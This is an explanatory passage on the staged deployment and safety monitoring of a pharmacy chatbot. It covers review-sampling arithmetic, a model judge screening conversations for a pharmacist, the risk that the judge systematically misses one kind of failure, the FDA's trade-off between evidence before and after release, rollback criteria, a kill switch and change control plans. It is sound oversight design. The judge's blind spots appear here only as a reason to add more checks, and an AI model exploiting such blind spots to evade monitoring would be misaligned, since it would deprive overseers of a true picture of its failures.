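| Stage | Conversations reviewed | Average number of dangerous answers by the first catch |
|---|---|---|
| Two branches | All | 1.1 |
| Fifty branches | 1 in 10 | 11 |
| Every branch | 1 in 1,000 | 1,111 |

The formula doesn't include the failure rate. A safer chatbot takes longer to produce 1,111 dangerous answers, but reviewers still miss about as many before they catch one. At a million questions a year and a failure rate of 1 in 5,000, a chatbot would give 200 dangerous answers a year, and reviewing a random 1 in 1,000 conversations would take more than five years on average to find one.

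After the full release, the chain could have a model judge screen every conversation and a pharmacist read those it flags. If the judge catches 90% of failures and the pharmacist recognises 90% of those she reads, the average falls to about 1.2. If the judge also wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, she has about 20,000 flags a year to read, or 330 hours of work at one a minute. The calculation assumes that the judge misses failures at random, but it may consistently overlook one kind, such as failures to ask about pregnancy. The chain should therefore also have pharmacists read a small random sample of all conversations, make it easy for customers to report problems, and ask some customers later what they did with the advice.

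These figures bear on the most disputed idea in the FDA's discussion paper, accepting more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists repeated benchmarking, clinicians' reviews of samples and checks for declining performance among the possible monitoring methods. Innolitics argues strongly for this exchange because a study before release tests one version on one group of people, whereas monitoring continues as both change and can find failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy has a commercial interest, since it helps companies get such devices approved, and it proposed a similar exchange to the FDA in 2024. Its argument is still sound for products whose failures are mild or reversible.

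The argument for relying on monitoring is much weaker when a single failure can kill, because monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened. Lenz also doubts that the FDA would actually accept less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterward. The agency's guidance on other devices already allows data collected after release to settle some remaining questions, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. A reasonable compromise would be to require less evidence before a small, closely monitored release and keep the full requirement for a large one.

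The conditions for moving between stages should be in writing before the first customer uses the product. The pharmacy chain might expand from two branches to fifty after 3,000 conversations with no dangerous answers, and return to two if reviewers confirm a dangerous answer. Someone also needs the authority to switch the chatbot off at any time without waiting for a committee. For the purchasing agent, the stages can limit spending as well as the number of customers, with a £10 cap in the first month that rises to £50 only after customers have shown they catch most planted errors.

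A change to the product can make results from earlier test stages out of date. The FDA is considering wider use of *predetermined change control plans*, in which a manufacturer describes future changes and the tests for each, and the agency approves the plan in advance. The pharmacy chain could write a similar plan without a regulator. Under it, correcting an opening time would require no new test, adding an instruction about doses would require running the full set of dose questions, and switching to a new model would require going back to shadow deployment.
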